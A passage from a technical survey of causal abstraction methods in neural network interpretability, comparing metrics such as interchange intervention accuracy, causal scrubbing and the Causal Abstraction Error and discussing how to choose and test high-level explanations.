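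The choice of inputs matters as much. In the hand-built equality network, h4 alone misses mismatches where x3 is larger, and pairing B2 with it gave an IIA of about 69%. Grouping the 256 swaps by the source's second pair gives very different scores.

| Second pair in the source | Swaps that give the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| x3 and x4 are equal | 75% |
| x4 is larger | 100% |
| x3 is larger | 25% |

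The failures are completely regular, but someone who sees only the 69% might think that the network follows the high-level model with some random error. If x3 never exceeded x4 in the dataset, the same alignment would score 100%, and the researcher would have no sign that h4 misses half of the mismatches.

IIA also compares only final answers. Suppose we add a variable D to the three-comparison model that records whether the first object is 1, and no other variable depends on D. We pair D with the disconnected unit from the discussion of probes, whose value depends only on the second pair. Swapping the value of D or of the unit never changes the answer, so the IIA for D is 100%, even though the unit has no information about the first object.

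Unmapped variables are a further problem because a swap leaves them at their base values. If one carries a second copy of the swapped variable, the copy may counteract the swap and lower IIA, so the score can reveal some omissions. But IIA never varies the unmapped variables by themselves, and it misses any influence that stays constant across the test inputs.

### Worst-case and average error

IIA is one of many possible ways to score a partial fit. Geiger and colleagues describe three choices behind any such score: how to measure the difference between two states, which interventions to draw and how often, and how to combine the results.

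The original proposal was much stricter than IIA. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, started from the view that high-level models in science are almost always approximate. The ideal gas law, for instance, is slightly wrong about every real gas and still extremely useful. They measured the error of a high-level model H by its worst failure:

error(L, H) = max over i of d( τ(Run(L, i)), Run(H, ω(i)) ).

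Here i ranges over all permitted interventions and inputs, and d is a distance between two high-level states. The error is the largest distance between the two sides of the consistency equation. H is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if the error is at most α, and exact abstraction is the case α = 0.

For systems with random background conditions, one score averages the distance over those conditions for each intervention, then takes the largest average. Another version measures the probability of an error of at least some size β. The scoring can also average over the different low-level ways to carry out one high-level intervention. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not intend to superheat one corner and freeze the rest to reach that average, so a sensible score should give that possibility little weight.

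If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, these choices give the h4 alignment an error of 31% averaged over all swaps, 75% averaged over bases for the worst kind of source, and 100% for the worst single swap.

When each answer is either right or wrong, the strict worst case shows only whether any swap fails, and in a large network some swap nearly always does. That worst case is also hard to find, since a sample can miss it. The middle figure is more useful because it identifies a type of input on which the explanation fails, though someone still has to decide how to sort the inputs into types. Beckers and colleagues also leave the choice of distance open, because two researchers who study the same system may care about different variables.

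### Deriving the replacements from the explanation

One way to reduce this freedom is to let the explanation determine which interventions to run. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does this by making every replacement that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the explanation is right.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the explanation is that part A checks whether the first exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D checks whether at least one of these two numbers does. Part C is supposed to be irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), we may replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 8 also exceeds 3. We may replace B's with its activation on any input whose second number exceeds 3, and C's with its activation on any input at all.

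The procedure works backwards from the output and draws new inputs at each step, so one run can combine activations from many inputs. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before. The score is the share of performance that remains, with 100% set at the network's normal loss and 0% at its loss when the labels are shuffled.

IIA usually measures whether changing a variable changes the answer as predicted, while causal scrubbing preserves the variable's value and checks whether the answer stays the same. Causal scrubbing also randomises the parts of the network that are irrelevant under the explanation, which interchange interventions leave alone.

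The replacement activations come from real inputs because setting a part to zero, or to its average, could damage the network even if the part carries no information that matters for the task. Later layers may rely on the part's usual range of values. Using its activation from a random input keeps that range and removes only the connection to the current input.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They tested one claim about which attention heads matter and two about how those heads compute their results. Combining the first claim with one of the other two preserved 88% of the performance, combining it with the other preserved 84%, and combining all three preserved 72%. For a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences, a simple explanation preserved 35%, and a revised one that allowed for more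 pathways preserved 86%.

The parenthesis results show why a higher score does not always mean a better explanation. A more specific explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. If an explanation treated every detail of the input as relevant, it would permit no replacements and score 100%. A score can also be too high because the explanation leaves out a part of the model that suppresses a rule of thumb. On inputs where the rule works, that part only hurts performance, so randomising it can make the explanation look more complete than it is.

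One author later wrote that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. The group stopped working on interpretability partly because of the low scores.

### Ten systems with known explanations

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests the scores themselves on ten systems with accepted high-level explanations. One is a gas of simulated particles, described by the ideal gas law. Another is the MOS 6502 processor, described by its logic gates or its instruction set. The rest are a predator-prey simulation, two models of heat flow, a model of a magnet, a gene network, two electronic circuits and a small transformer.

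For each system, they wrote the translation between levels by hand and made invalid versions, for example by reversing a comparison in the transformer's high-level model or raising the density of the gas. They then tested more than thirty metrics. Some compare only outputs, some compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs, some measure what information the internal states contain, and the rest intervene on the system. After rescaling every metric to a 0–1 range, they required each to give an error of at most 0.10 on valid explanations and at least 0.15 on invalid ones.

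Metrics based on causal abstraction separated valid from invalid explanations most reliably. Many of the others assigned high error to correct explanations, missed incorrect ones, or applied to only a few systems. This is good evidence for testing explanations by intervention. However, the only neural network among the ten systems is a transformer that a compiler built from a short program, and trained networks are messier.

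Six further experiments contained deliberate errors that ordinary observation would not reveal. Méloux and colleagues propose a metric called the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), which includes a test of unmapped variables. The table shows which of the six cases IIA detected and which CAE detected with that test switched off. With the test switched on, CAE detected all six.

| Error in the explanation | IIA | CAE without the unmapped test |
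|---|---|---|
| 1. It omits a resource that changes the final number of prey | missed | missed |
| 2. It omits two switches, a and b, that turn the output on when they differ | missed | missed |
| 3. It has m = 3x instead of m = 2x, and a later step compensates | missed | detected |
| 4. It has m affecting y, but m has no effect | detected | detected |
| 5. It has the wrong threshold for m, which matters only at a value that no input produces | detected | detected |
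| 6. It has no effect of m on y, but there is one | missed | detected |

Two of the IIA results are surprising. In the sixth experiment, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation has y = 3x + 2. If the base has x = 0 and the source has x = 1, swapping m makes y equal 5 in the system, but the explanation predicts 2. An interchange intervention should therefore detect this error. It should miss the error in the fifth experiment, because values of m taken from real runs never include the one that would reveal it. The reported pattern probably depends on how Méloux and colleagues implemented or sampled the swaps. By the standard definition, IIA would still miss four of the six errors, but these would include the fifth and not the sixth.

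Some of these misses are more serious than others. In the third experiment, the explanation becomes exactly right if we translate m as 1.5 times its value in the system. IIA does not require anyone to state how values translate, so it cannot detect an error in the translation. The fifth miss matters only if the explanation is supposed to cover values that never occur. The first two are more worrying because the explanation leaves out a real influence on the output.

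### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux and colleagues define CAE as the average gap between the two sides of the consistency equation:

CAE = average over i of D( Run(H, ω(i)), τ(Run(L, i)) ).

D measures the difference between two sets of high-level values. It can include intermediate variables, so it can detect errors that cancel out before the output. In the top-down version, the researcher picks one or more high-level variables at random, sets them to random values, and chooses a random low-level state that translates to those values. In the bottom-up version, the researcher changes the low-level system first and translates the change. Both versions give 0 for the same explanations, but their scores can differ when the fit is imperfect.

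Some of the interventions also overwrite unmapped variables with random values to test whether they matter. The high-level model does not change, since the explanation treats these variables as irrelevant. Any effect on the translated result therefore adds to the error. In the second experiment, the output is on if m is on or if a and b differ. When m is off, random values of a and b turn the output on half the time, although the explanation predicts it stays off.

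CAE can penalise a correct explanation of a neural network. In the hand-built equality network, the second hidden layer is unmapped, but the answer passes through it, so setting k1 to 1 on the input (1,1,1,1) changes the answer to "no". Méloux and colleagues exempt such variables in their two electronic circuits by declaring them internal. An analyst who uses CAE on a network therefore has to decide which unmapped units carry out steps of the explanation and which are supposed to be irrelevant, and the score depends on that decision.

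Random noise is also a harsher test than resampling activations from other inputs, as in causal scrubbing, because noise can push activations outside their natural range. Resampling would probably be better for language models.

There is also little evidence for the unmapped test, because most of the ten systems have no unmapped variables to perturb. The gene network has some, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the logic circuit does. Support for the test comes mainly from the first two constructed experiments.

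Finally, CAE needs an explicit translation rule that works in both directions. For the carry in a language model, researchers would have to specify which activations count as "carry 1" and be able to produce such an activation. Interchange interventions avoid this by copying activations from real runs, which is a large part of their appeal.

The gas simulation shows what a graded score can add. Méloux and colleagues changed the ideal gas law so that pressure depended on temperature raised to some power. CAE was near 0 for the correct power of 1 and rose to about 0.7 for a power of 0.5 and 0.42 for 1.5. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of particles, stayed accurate at higher densities than the ideal gas law did. At low density both equations scored close to 0, and the ideal gas law had the lower error in two of the three set-ups. Each of those scores came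 from only ten samples, so such small differences are not a good basis for choosing between two models.

### How many interventions it takes to find an error

On most of the benchmark, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish valid from invalid explanations. Méloux and colleagues had the advantage of comparing repeated scores for an explanation known to be wrong with scores for one known to be right, which researchers normally can't do. The errors in the invalid explanations also tended to show up often.

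The general calculation is simple. If an error shows up in a fraction p of interventions, the chance of missing it in n independent interventions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, we need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Méloux and colleagues used transformers compiled to rank the tokens in a sequence to check how the number of interventions needed to detect a wrong explanation grows. The wrong explanation gives the first token the highest rank whenever it should have the lowest. For sequences of ℓ different tokens in random order, this happens in one sequence out of ℓ. They report that an analytic calculation gives about 2.5ℓ interventions for a 95% chance of detection, which is 2.5/p because p = 1/ℓ here, and that the number they measured grows almost linearly with ℓ.

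| Share of interventions that show the error | Exact number for 95% | 3/p | 2.5/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 in 3 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 15 | 44 | 45 | 37.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 | 2,500 |

The figure of 2.5/p is about right for very short sequences, where 3/p is slightly too high. For rare errors, 2.5/p is too low and gives a 92% chance of detection instead of 95%. The measurements need not match either formula exactly, because they used a statistical comparison of many scores rather than looking for one failure.

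The number of interventions needed depends only on how often the error shows up, not on the size of the network, though each intervention takes more compute in a larger network. If an error shows up in 1% of interventions, a test of 30 will miss it about three times out of four. If 300 interventions produce no failures, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1% for the kind of intervention sampled.

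### Certified scores

When some swaps fail, the question becomes how precisely the sample measures the failure rate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a score as an estimate of an average over two distributions that the researcher must state in advance, one for inputs and one for interventions. If each result lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate from n independent tests is within

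√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true average. For 95% confidence and 500 swaps, this is 6 percentage points, so an observed IIA of 80% means a true value between 74% and 86%. Getting within one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

This guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes n beforehand. Someone who checks the score after every batch and stops when it looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky run. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every test and guarantee that, with 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any time. In the simplest construction, the interval after test n may be wrong with probability 6δ/(π²n²), and these probabilities add up to δ over all n. The resulting intervals are wider than the one for a fixed n, at about 13 points either side after 500 swaps.

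A second construction requires fewer tests. Suppose a gambler bets against each possible value of the true score. A value is ruled out once the gambler's money has grown twentyfold betting against it. If the results vary little, the wrong values are ruled out quickly. In Asiaee's experiments, this reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

The method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps that they expect to fail. They draw some swaps from the stated distribution and others from one aimed at likely failures, then give less weight to the types they oversampled so that the estimate still applies to the stated distribution. In one test, this raised the number of swaps needed to certify a good score from 64 to 131, so it is better suited to finding failures than to certifying good scores.

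Asiaee's results on a classifier of handwritten digits show how much the stated distribution matters. The explanation being tested was a smaller network that kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. Each test swapped each remaining unit with a fixed probability. With a probability of 0.1, the best reduced network agreed with the original 99% of the time, and 64 tests certified a score of at least 90%. With a probability of 0.5, the same reduced network agreed only 69% of the time. Both figures are precise and correct, but they measure agreement under different distributions of swaps.

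The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent, so a thousand pairs built from a few dozen sentences may contain less evidence than their number suggests. The researcher must also choose the claim before testing it. Someone who tests 1,600 locations and reports the best one must correct for all 1,600. With 500 swaps at each location, the simplest correction increases the margin from 6 points to more than 10. The researcher can avoid the correction by selecting a location first and then testing it once on new pairs.

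Asiaee says explicitly that the method certifies an estimate but does not establish whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure. A map contrived to pass would get an equally narrow interval.

### What should count as success

None of these methods gives a general threshold. Méloux and colleagues based their limits of 0.10 and 0.15 on results from their own benchmark, and Asiaee leaves the target to the user. A fixed pass mark for IIA would make little sense because baselines differ between tasks. Alpaca's IIA of 0.90 on the boundary checks was convincing partly because random rotations scored much lower, but 0.90 would be poor on a task where the model scores 0.85 without any intervention.

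A threshold also depends on what the explanation is for. A good average score may be enough for steering a model's answers on familiar prompts. Ruling out a rare behaviour requires a low failure rate on the inputs where it could occur, and those inputs may barely affect the average.

Researchers have not agreed on which inputs to use either. Restricting the test to inputs where the explanation works raises the score. This is misleading if the restriction comes from discarding failures afterwards, but legitimate if the researcher states it and tests it on new data. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) explores dividing the inputs among several models. Asiaee recommends reporting scores for several intervention distributions, from mild to severe, which would at least show how much the result depends on the choice of distribution.

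One researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing has since given up on such scores. This person doubts that faithful explanations of realistic models are feasible, and thinks researchers should judge methods that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks. Such tasks make it easier to decide how well a method must perform, but a method can succeed at them with a wrong account of the network, so they cannot replace a test of whether the explanation is true.

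## Choosing the high-level model to test

All of these scores judge a high-level model that someone has already proposed. A low score does not suggest a better one.

### Where candidates come from

Researchers usually start from the task. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* proposes a workflow in which the high-level model captures what a task's examples have in common, such as an algorithm that solves them all. Other candidates come from theories from outside neural network research. Hierarchical equality has a history in research on human and animal reasoning, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tested a model based on natural logic, a system for drawing inferences directly from the words of a sentence. Researchers also reuse mechanisms from earlier studies of networks, or guess a computation from the shape of the activations.

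Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps. Researchers test only the few that someone has thought of, such as the four models of the price task that Wu and colleagues tried on Alpaca.

### When the true computation is not on the list

Suppose we give a language model the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Earlier studies had found that language models answer by finding the position of Tim's group, here the fourth, and retrieving the item from that group. The evidence was strong for lists of two or three groups.

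*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of 20 groups. In Gemma 2 2B, the positional model predicted the effect of swaps well at the start and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the predicted one, as if the position had become imprecise.

They proposed two further mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model carries the name in the question and looks up its partner. In the reflexive mechanism, it carries a pointer to the answer itself. The second makes sense because these models can only pass information forwards through a text. In "Tim loves tea", nothing about tea can reach the position of "Tim", so a question about who loves tea needs some other route.

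To tell the three apart, the researchers built a source prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They took the whole vector at the last token of this prompt and swapped it into the run on the first prompt, which would otherwise give "tea".

| What the vector carries | Value in the source | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
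| Position of the group | second | jam |
| Name in the question | Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer | pie | pie |

Testing only the positional model would have counted "ale" and "pie" as the same kind of failure. The pair cannot distinguish a pointer to "pie" from the finished answer "pie", so Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked that separately. A causal model that mixes all three mechanisms, with weights that depend on position, had 95% agreement with the network's output probabilities. They found the same pattern of mixing in nine networks with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

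The positional model was a reasonable candidate and had passed real tests. It failed only when the researchers changed the length of the list, and they could learn from its failures only once they had rival models that predicted specific wrong answers.

### Too little structure or too much

One way to avoid leaving anything out is to propose a very detailed model. The most detailed is the network itself, which is a causal model and fits itself perfectly. However, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) remarks that the purpose of a highly complex abstraction is unclear when the network is already available. At the other extreme, the trivial model has nothing between the inputs and the output.

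Pîslar and colleagues studied the range in between. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10, and it learned to do so without error. Each of their candidate models has one intermediate variable, which holds a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the total. For example, if the variable is X + Y, the base input is 4 + 2 + 8 and the source input is 3 + 9 + 7, replacing the base's value of X + Y with the source's should change the answer from 14 to 12 + 8 = 20.

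Up to layer 4, DAS could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it could find only the total. In the layers between, every candidate fit partly, and X + Y fit better than the other two pairs. The total scored 100% at every layer, but that model is trivial because the total is the answer.

### Using different models for different inputs

A partial fit might mean that the network has already added X and Y on some inputs but not on others. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several models and assign each input to one of them, using the trivial model for inputs that no other model explains. They measure the resulting hypothesis by its strength, which is the share of inputs assigned to non-trivial models, and its faithfulness, which is its IIA.

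The assignment works as follows.

1. For each candidate, run swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs. The pair scores 1 if both swaps give the predicted answer, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Choose the IIA that each candidate must reach on its own inputs.
3. For each candidate, start with the inputs that work with the most others, and keep adding inputs while the average score within the group stays high enough.
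4. Keep the candidate with the largest group, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.

One of their illustrations has eight inputs, and the better candidate's IIA averages only 0.29 over all 28 pairs. With a required IIA of 0.4, the procedure finds five inputs whose pairs average 0.45 under that candidate. The other candidate explains none of the remaining three, so the procedure assigns them to the trivial model, and the strength is 5/8.

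The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. One could work out the brackets first and then apply the outer "not", or first rewrite the expression as "X or not Y". At layer 10, no single candidate explained more than about half of the inputs with an IIA of 100%, while one combination of two explained 75% and another 88%. When the required IIA was 80%, every candidate explained all the inputs on its own, so combining them gained nothing. Combinations also helped mainly at a required IIA of 90% or more on the addition task.

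Some of this advantage is automatic, because the procedure takes the best single candidate first and then uses others on the remaining inputs. Adding a candidate can therefore hardly reduce coverage, so the size of the gain is what matters, and it is large here.

The scores also leave out swaps between inputs assigned to different models. If two models are each assigned half of the inputs, about half of all pairs go untested. With enough models, each input could have its own group, leaving no swaps between different inputs that could fail. A combination is therefore more convincing if it uses few models and a simple rule determines which one applies.

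### Bucketing

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-step procedure for finding such a rule and using it to improve the candidate.

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for one variable of the candidate, with DAS or any other method.
3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point, and join two inputs if the swaps in both directions give the predicted answer. Then look for a large group in which nearly all pairs are joined. This group is the "target bucket".
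4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* had already looked for the largest group of inputs in which every pair is joined. A single failed swap excludes an input from the group, and finding the largest such group is computationally hard. Li and colleagues require only 98% of pairs to be joined. They start from each of the ten best-connected inputs, add one input at a time, and keep the largest group they find. They can then remove that group and search for another.

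Their main example uses GPT-2 Small, trained to judge six tokens t0 to t5. The answer is

o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3,

where o1 is true if t2 and t4 differ, o2 is true if t0 and t5 differ, and o3 is true if t1 and t3 match. We can write o4 for "o1 and o2". Li and colleagues deliberately started with a candidate that contained only the final answer, o5. DAS found it almost perfectly at the end of the computation, but also found an earlier location, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

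The bucket at this earlier location contained only inputs where o4 is false. On those inputs o5 equals o3, so a location that stores only o3 would look as if it stored the whole answer. The table shows what should happen if this location stores only o3.

| Source | Base | Candidate predicts | Network answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 true | any | true | true |
| o3 false, o4 false | o4 false | false | false |
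| o3 false, o4 false | o4 true | false | true |
| o3 false, o4 true | o4 false | true | false |
| o3 false, o4 true | o4 true | true | true |

The swap fails only when o3 is false in the source and o4 differs between the two inputs. In the data, o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time, so if they are independent, o4 is true a quarter of the time. It then differs in 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8 of pairs, and the failure rate is 1/2 × 3/8, or about 19%. The expected IIA is therefore about 0.81, close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured. Their result probably reflects a nearly clean copy of one part of the answer rather than a noisy copy of the whole answer.

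They then added o4 to the candidate and repeated the procedure. DAS found o4 almost perfectly at one location and less well at an earlier one in layer 5. There, o1 was false for every input in the target bucket, which suggested splitting o4 into o1 and o2. After two rounds, the candidate had gone from having no internal structure to being the full formula.

This improves on a single score, but the researchers knew the formula, so they could recognise o4 when they looked at the bucket. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would have to work out what the inputs in a bucket have in common. Li and colleagues also conclude that the network does not use the equivalent formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)". Searching for that formula's own intermediate variables would test this conclusion more directly.

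A bucket can also be consistent just because its answer never varies. When o4 is true, the answer is always true, so no swap within that bucket should change the answer, and a swap with no effect would score 100%. The second round has the same problem, because o4 is false whenever o1 is false. The first bucket is better evidence because its answer varies with o3.

### Buckets in pretrained models

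Li and colleagues also tested the positional model of entity binding on Gemma 2 2B, using lists of ten groups. Only 24% of pairs were joined. The target bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three groups or the last, so the procedure automatically found the model's weakness in the middle of the list, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by inspecting each position.

A classifier that used only these positions picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%, and 81% of pairs were joined. If the four positions are about equally common, only a quarter of those pairs share a position, so swaps with no effect could not produce this result. A classifier that used sparse autoencoder features did better, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of pairs joined, so the positions alone do not fully describe where the candidate works.

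The third test used Llama 3.1 8B and the RAVEL benchmark to study the language spoken in a city. DAS was trained to find a subspace that changes the language without changing other attributes, but the subspace it learned had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out pairs. Two clear buckets emerged, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Within each bucket, the base and source have the same language, so the swap should not change the answer. The buckets therefore mostly show that swaps between languages fail, not that the subspace holds the language even for English. Li and colleagues also interpret them as evidence of these failures.

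A simple safeguard would be to require the variable to take several values within a bucket and to score only the swaps that should change the answer. Bucketing still requires a task and a first candidate. Most of the experiments also involve one variable at a time, and with several interacting variables, errors may accumulate until no large bucket remains.

### How Llama adds months

Language models arrange their representations of days and months in circles, so a model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by starting at August and moving six steps around the circle to February. It might instead number the months, compute 6 + 8 = 14 and convert 14 into February. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested both hypotheses on Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

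The first high-level model contained the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. DAS found all three around layer 18, with IIAs of 93%, 98% and 85%. But this model cannot distinguish the two candidates, because moving around the circle and adding both end at February. The candidates differ in an intermediate value, which is 14 for adding and "February" for moving around the circle.

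The researchers exposed this value by taking the activations from a question about months, "six months after August", and putting them into a plain addition prompt. The output should be 14 if the model had added 8 and 6, or 2 if it had moved around a circle of 12.

The model usually gave 14, and sometimes 114. Counting both, the swap produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, and it never produced the name of a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March. A circle with 12 positions could not distinguish the two sums. Swaps in the other direction also worked. For example, the activations from "6 + 8" made the model answer a question about months with "February".

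This is stronger evidence than a high IIA for either candidate would have been. The researchers trained a separate subspace for each task and then combined the two, so no training had rewarded the effect across tasks. Other results agree with it. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of them when it was larger. If the model moved around a circle, passing December should not affect its accuracy. For questions Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", swaps into addition still gave the right sum 63% of the time. In those cases, Llama had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the sum.

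Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and larger round numbers, which suit base-10 numbers but not a cycle of 12.

The evidence is weaker for days of the week. To make the swaps fit, the researchers had to count Monday as 5, but when they steered the model's answers directly, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. Choosing a numbering after seeing the results makes it easier for the candidate to fit. Steering also required pushing activations to ten times their usual size, so it is weaker evidence about normal runs than the swaps are.

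The circle exists in the model, but at the final token the researchers could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. A theory that predicts the shape of a representation can therefore help researchers choose an alignment map and still suggest the wrong high-level model.

### Having machines propose the candidates

Language models can already write plausible hypotheses about parts of a network. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent that observes a component, proposes what it does, and writes code to test the proposal by intervention. If the test fails, the agent tries again, up to three times. They ran it on 84 small transformers whose 163 relevant components follow known programs.

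The agent chose the right role out of five for 79% of components with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent described the overall task correctly in 83% of cases. The hypotheses from the three commercial models almost always followed from what the agent had observed, but the agent had more trouble testing them. Many of the planned tests were incomplete, and only 52% of attempts to run code succeeded with GPT-5.4. Removing the testing stage lowered Gemini's accuracy in describing the task from 83% to 69%.

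The agent also explained ten components that another study had linked to three-number addition in Llama 3 8B. Human judges marked eight explanations as correct when the agent used Claude, six when it used GPT-5.4 and one when it used Gemini. With Gemini, the agent often misidentified signals that merely accompany the answer as causes of it. In both settings, people had already located the components, and the agent explained them one by one. These explanations would still have to be turned into a causal model, with variables and rules that predict the result of every swap.

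It is also hard to know whether an agent has discovered anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 with published explanations of six tasks. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked once. For at least one task, the model showed signs of having memorized the published explanation. The published explanations were also not always reliable. One study had labelled a component of Pythia 160M a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one, but that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

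Another approach derives the candidate from the network's weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate a small transformer into a program in a language designed to mirror transformer operations. The translation is exact if a linear step can replace a normalising step in each layer. The full program is exponentially large, so they use interventions to remove the parts that have little effect, then replace the remaining matrices with simple named operations where possible. They accept the result if it matches the network's output on at least 90% of inputs.

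This often produced short, readable programs for networks that also worked on inputs longer than their training inputs. One program finds the most common symbol by counting, and another checks brackets by keeping a count. It did not work for networks that failed on longer inputs, perhaps because those networks do not follow any short program. *Weights to Code* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by training a special kind of transformer that becomes fully discrete, which makes its algorithm easier to extract. This does not help with existing models.

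Neither method needs a guess about the algorithm, but their successes have been on small networks with clearly defined tasks. Some causal inference methods also learn an abstraction without a proposed model. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) does this under assumptions about the low-level system.

### Is the shortest description the right one?

As more high-level models are proposed, we have more need of a rule for choosing among them. A natural rule is to prefer the model with the shortest description, and some methods already use description length as a training objective. For example, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and trains them so that each input needs only a few simple components.

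*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a short description of the weights used on an input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and calls finding a general measure of computational simplicity an open problem. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) splits description length into the length needed to describe the structure, which is objective, and the length needed to interpret the parts, which depends on the reader. Even with an agreed measure, several explanations may be equally simple. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), simplicity did not single out one explanation.

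For causal abstraction, a description of the high-level model alone is not enough, because the trivial model would always win. A better criterion would add up four costs:

total = model + alignment + rule for the inputs covered + swap results left unexplained.

The trivial model has a short description, but it doesn't explain the results of swaps inside the network. Using the network itself as the high-level model explains all of them but makes the first term enormous. When the fit depends on a very flexible alignment map, the second term is larger.

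The third term shows why the classifier in bucketing matters. If a model covers 48 of 64 inputs and no rule describes them, listing them takes about 49 bits. The rule "all inputs where o4 is false" takes far fewer bits once o4 is in the model.

To use such a criterion, researchers would have to choose a language for writing high-level models, a measure of a map's complexity, and the set of swaps to explain, all before the search. Choosing the language is probably the hardest. The circular model of month arithmetic is very short in a language with a built-in operation for moving around a circle of 12, but in a language with only ordinary arithmetic it has to include the same conversion that the addition model needs.

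Even with a well-defined measure, simplicity would not be a reliable guide to what a network does. Moving around the circle takes one step, while adding and then converting takes two. Llama appears to use the two-step method, perhaps because it reuses addition that other tasks also require. A measure applied only to months would not account for this reuse. If Feucht and colleagues had chosen the shorter of two models that fitted the month questions, they might well have chosen the wrong one. The swap into a plain addition prompt let them decide between the models because the two predicted different numbers.

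## When several models pass the same test

Often nobody has found a swap that separates the candidates, as one did for month arithmetic, and several high-level models pass every test.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* applies this idea to neural networks, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have set. Identifiability can fail because different algorithms fit the same network, or because one algorithm fits the network in several places. Explanations conflict only if they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail, so an account of a gas in terms of temperature does not conflict with one in terms of molecules.

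### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

The researchers trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one input is on.

Their first search started from the network. They ran every circuit (a subset of the units and connections) by itself and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly, then listed every way to read the units of those circuits as logic gates. Their second search started from the algorithm, as causal abstraction does. They took formulas for XOR, tried to match the formulas' intermediate steps to groups of units, and kept the alignments with an IIA of 100%. They report full counts for two networks with this layout.

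| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR alone | 85 | 59 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tested | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that fit | 2 | 4 |
| Alignments with an IIA of 100% | 159 | 12 |

Some of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. In one circuit of the second network, the output depends on two units, p and q, whose values can be (1,1), (0,1) or (1,0). The output can be read as "not p" or as "q and not p". These readings disagree only at (0,0), which no input produces. The search for readings used only ordinary runs, but taking p and q from two different source inputs would produce (0,0) and could show which reading is right.

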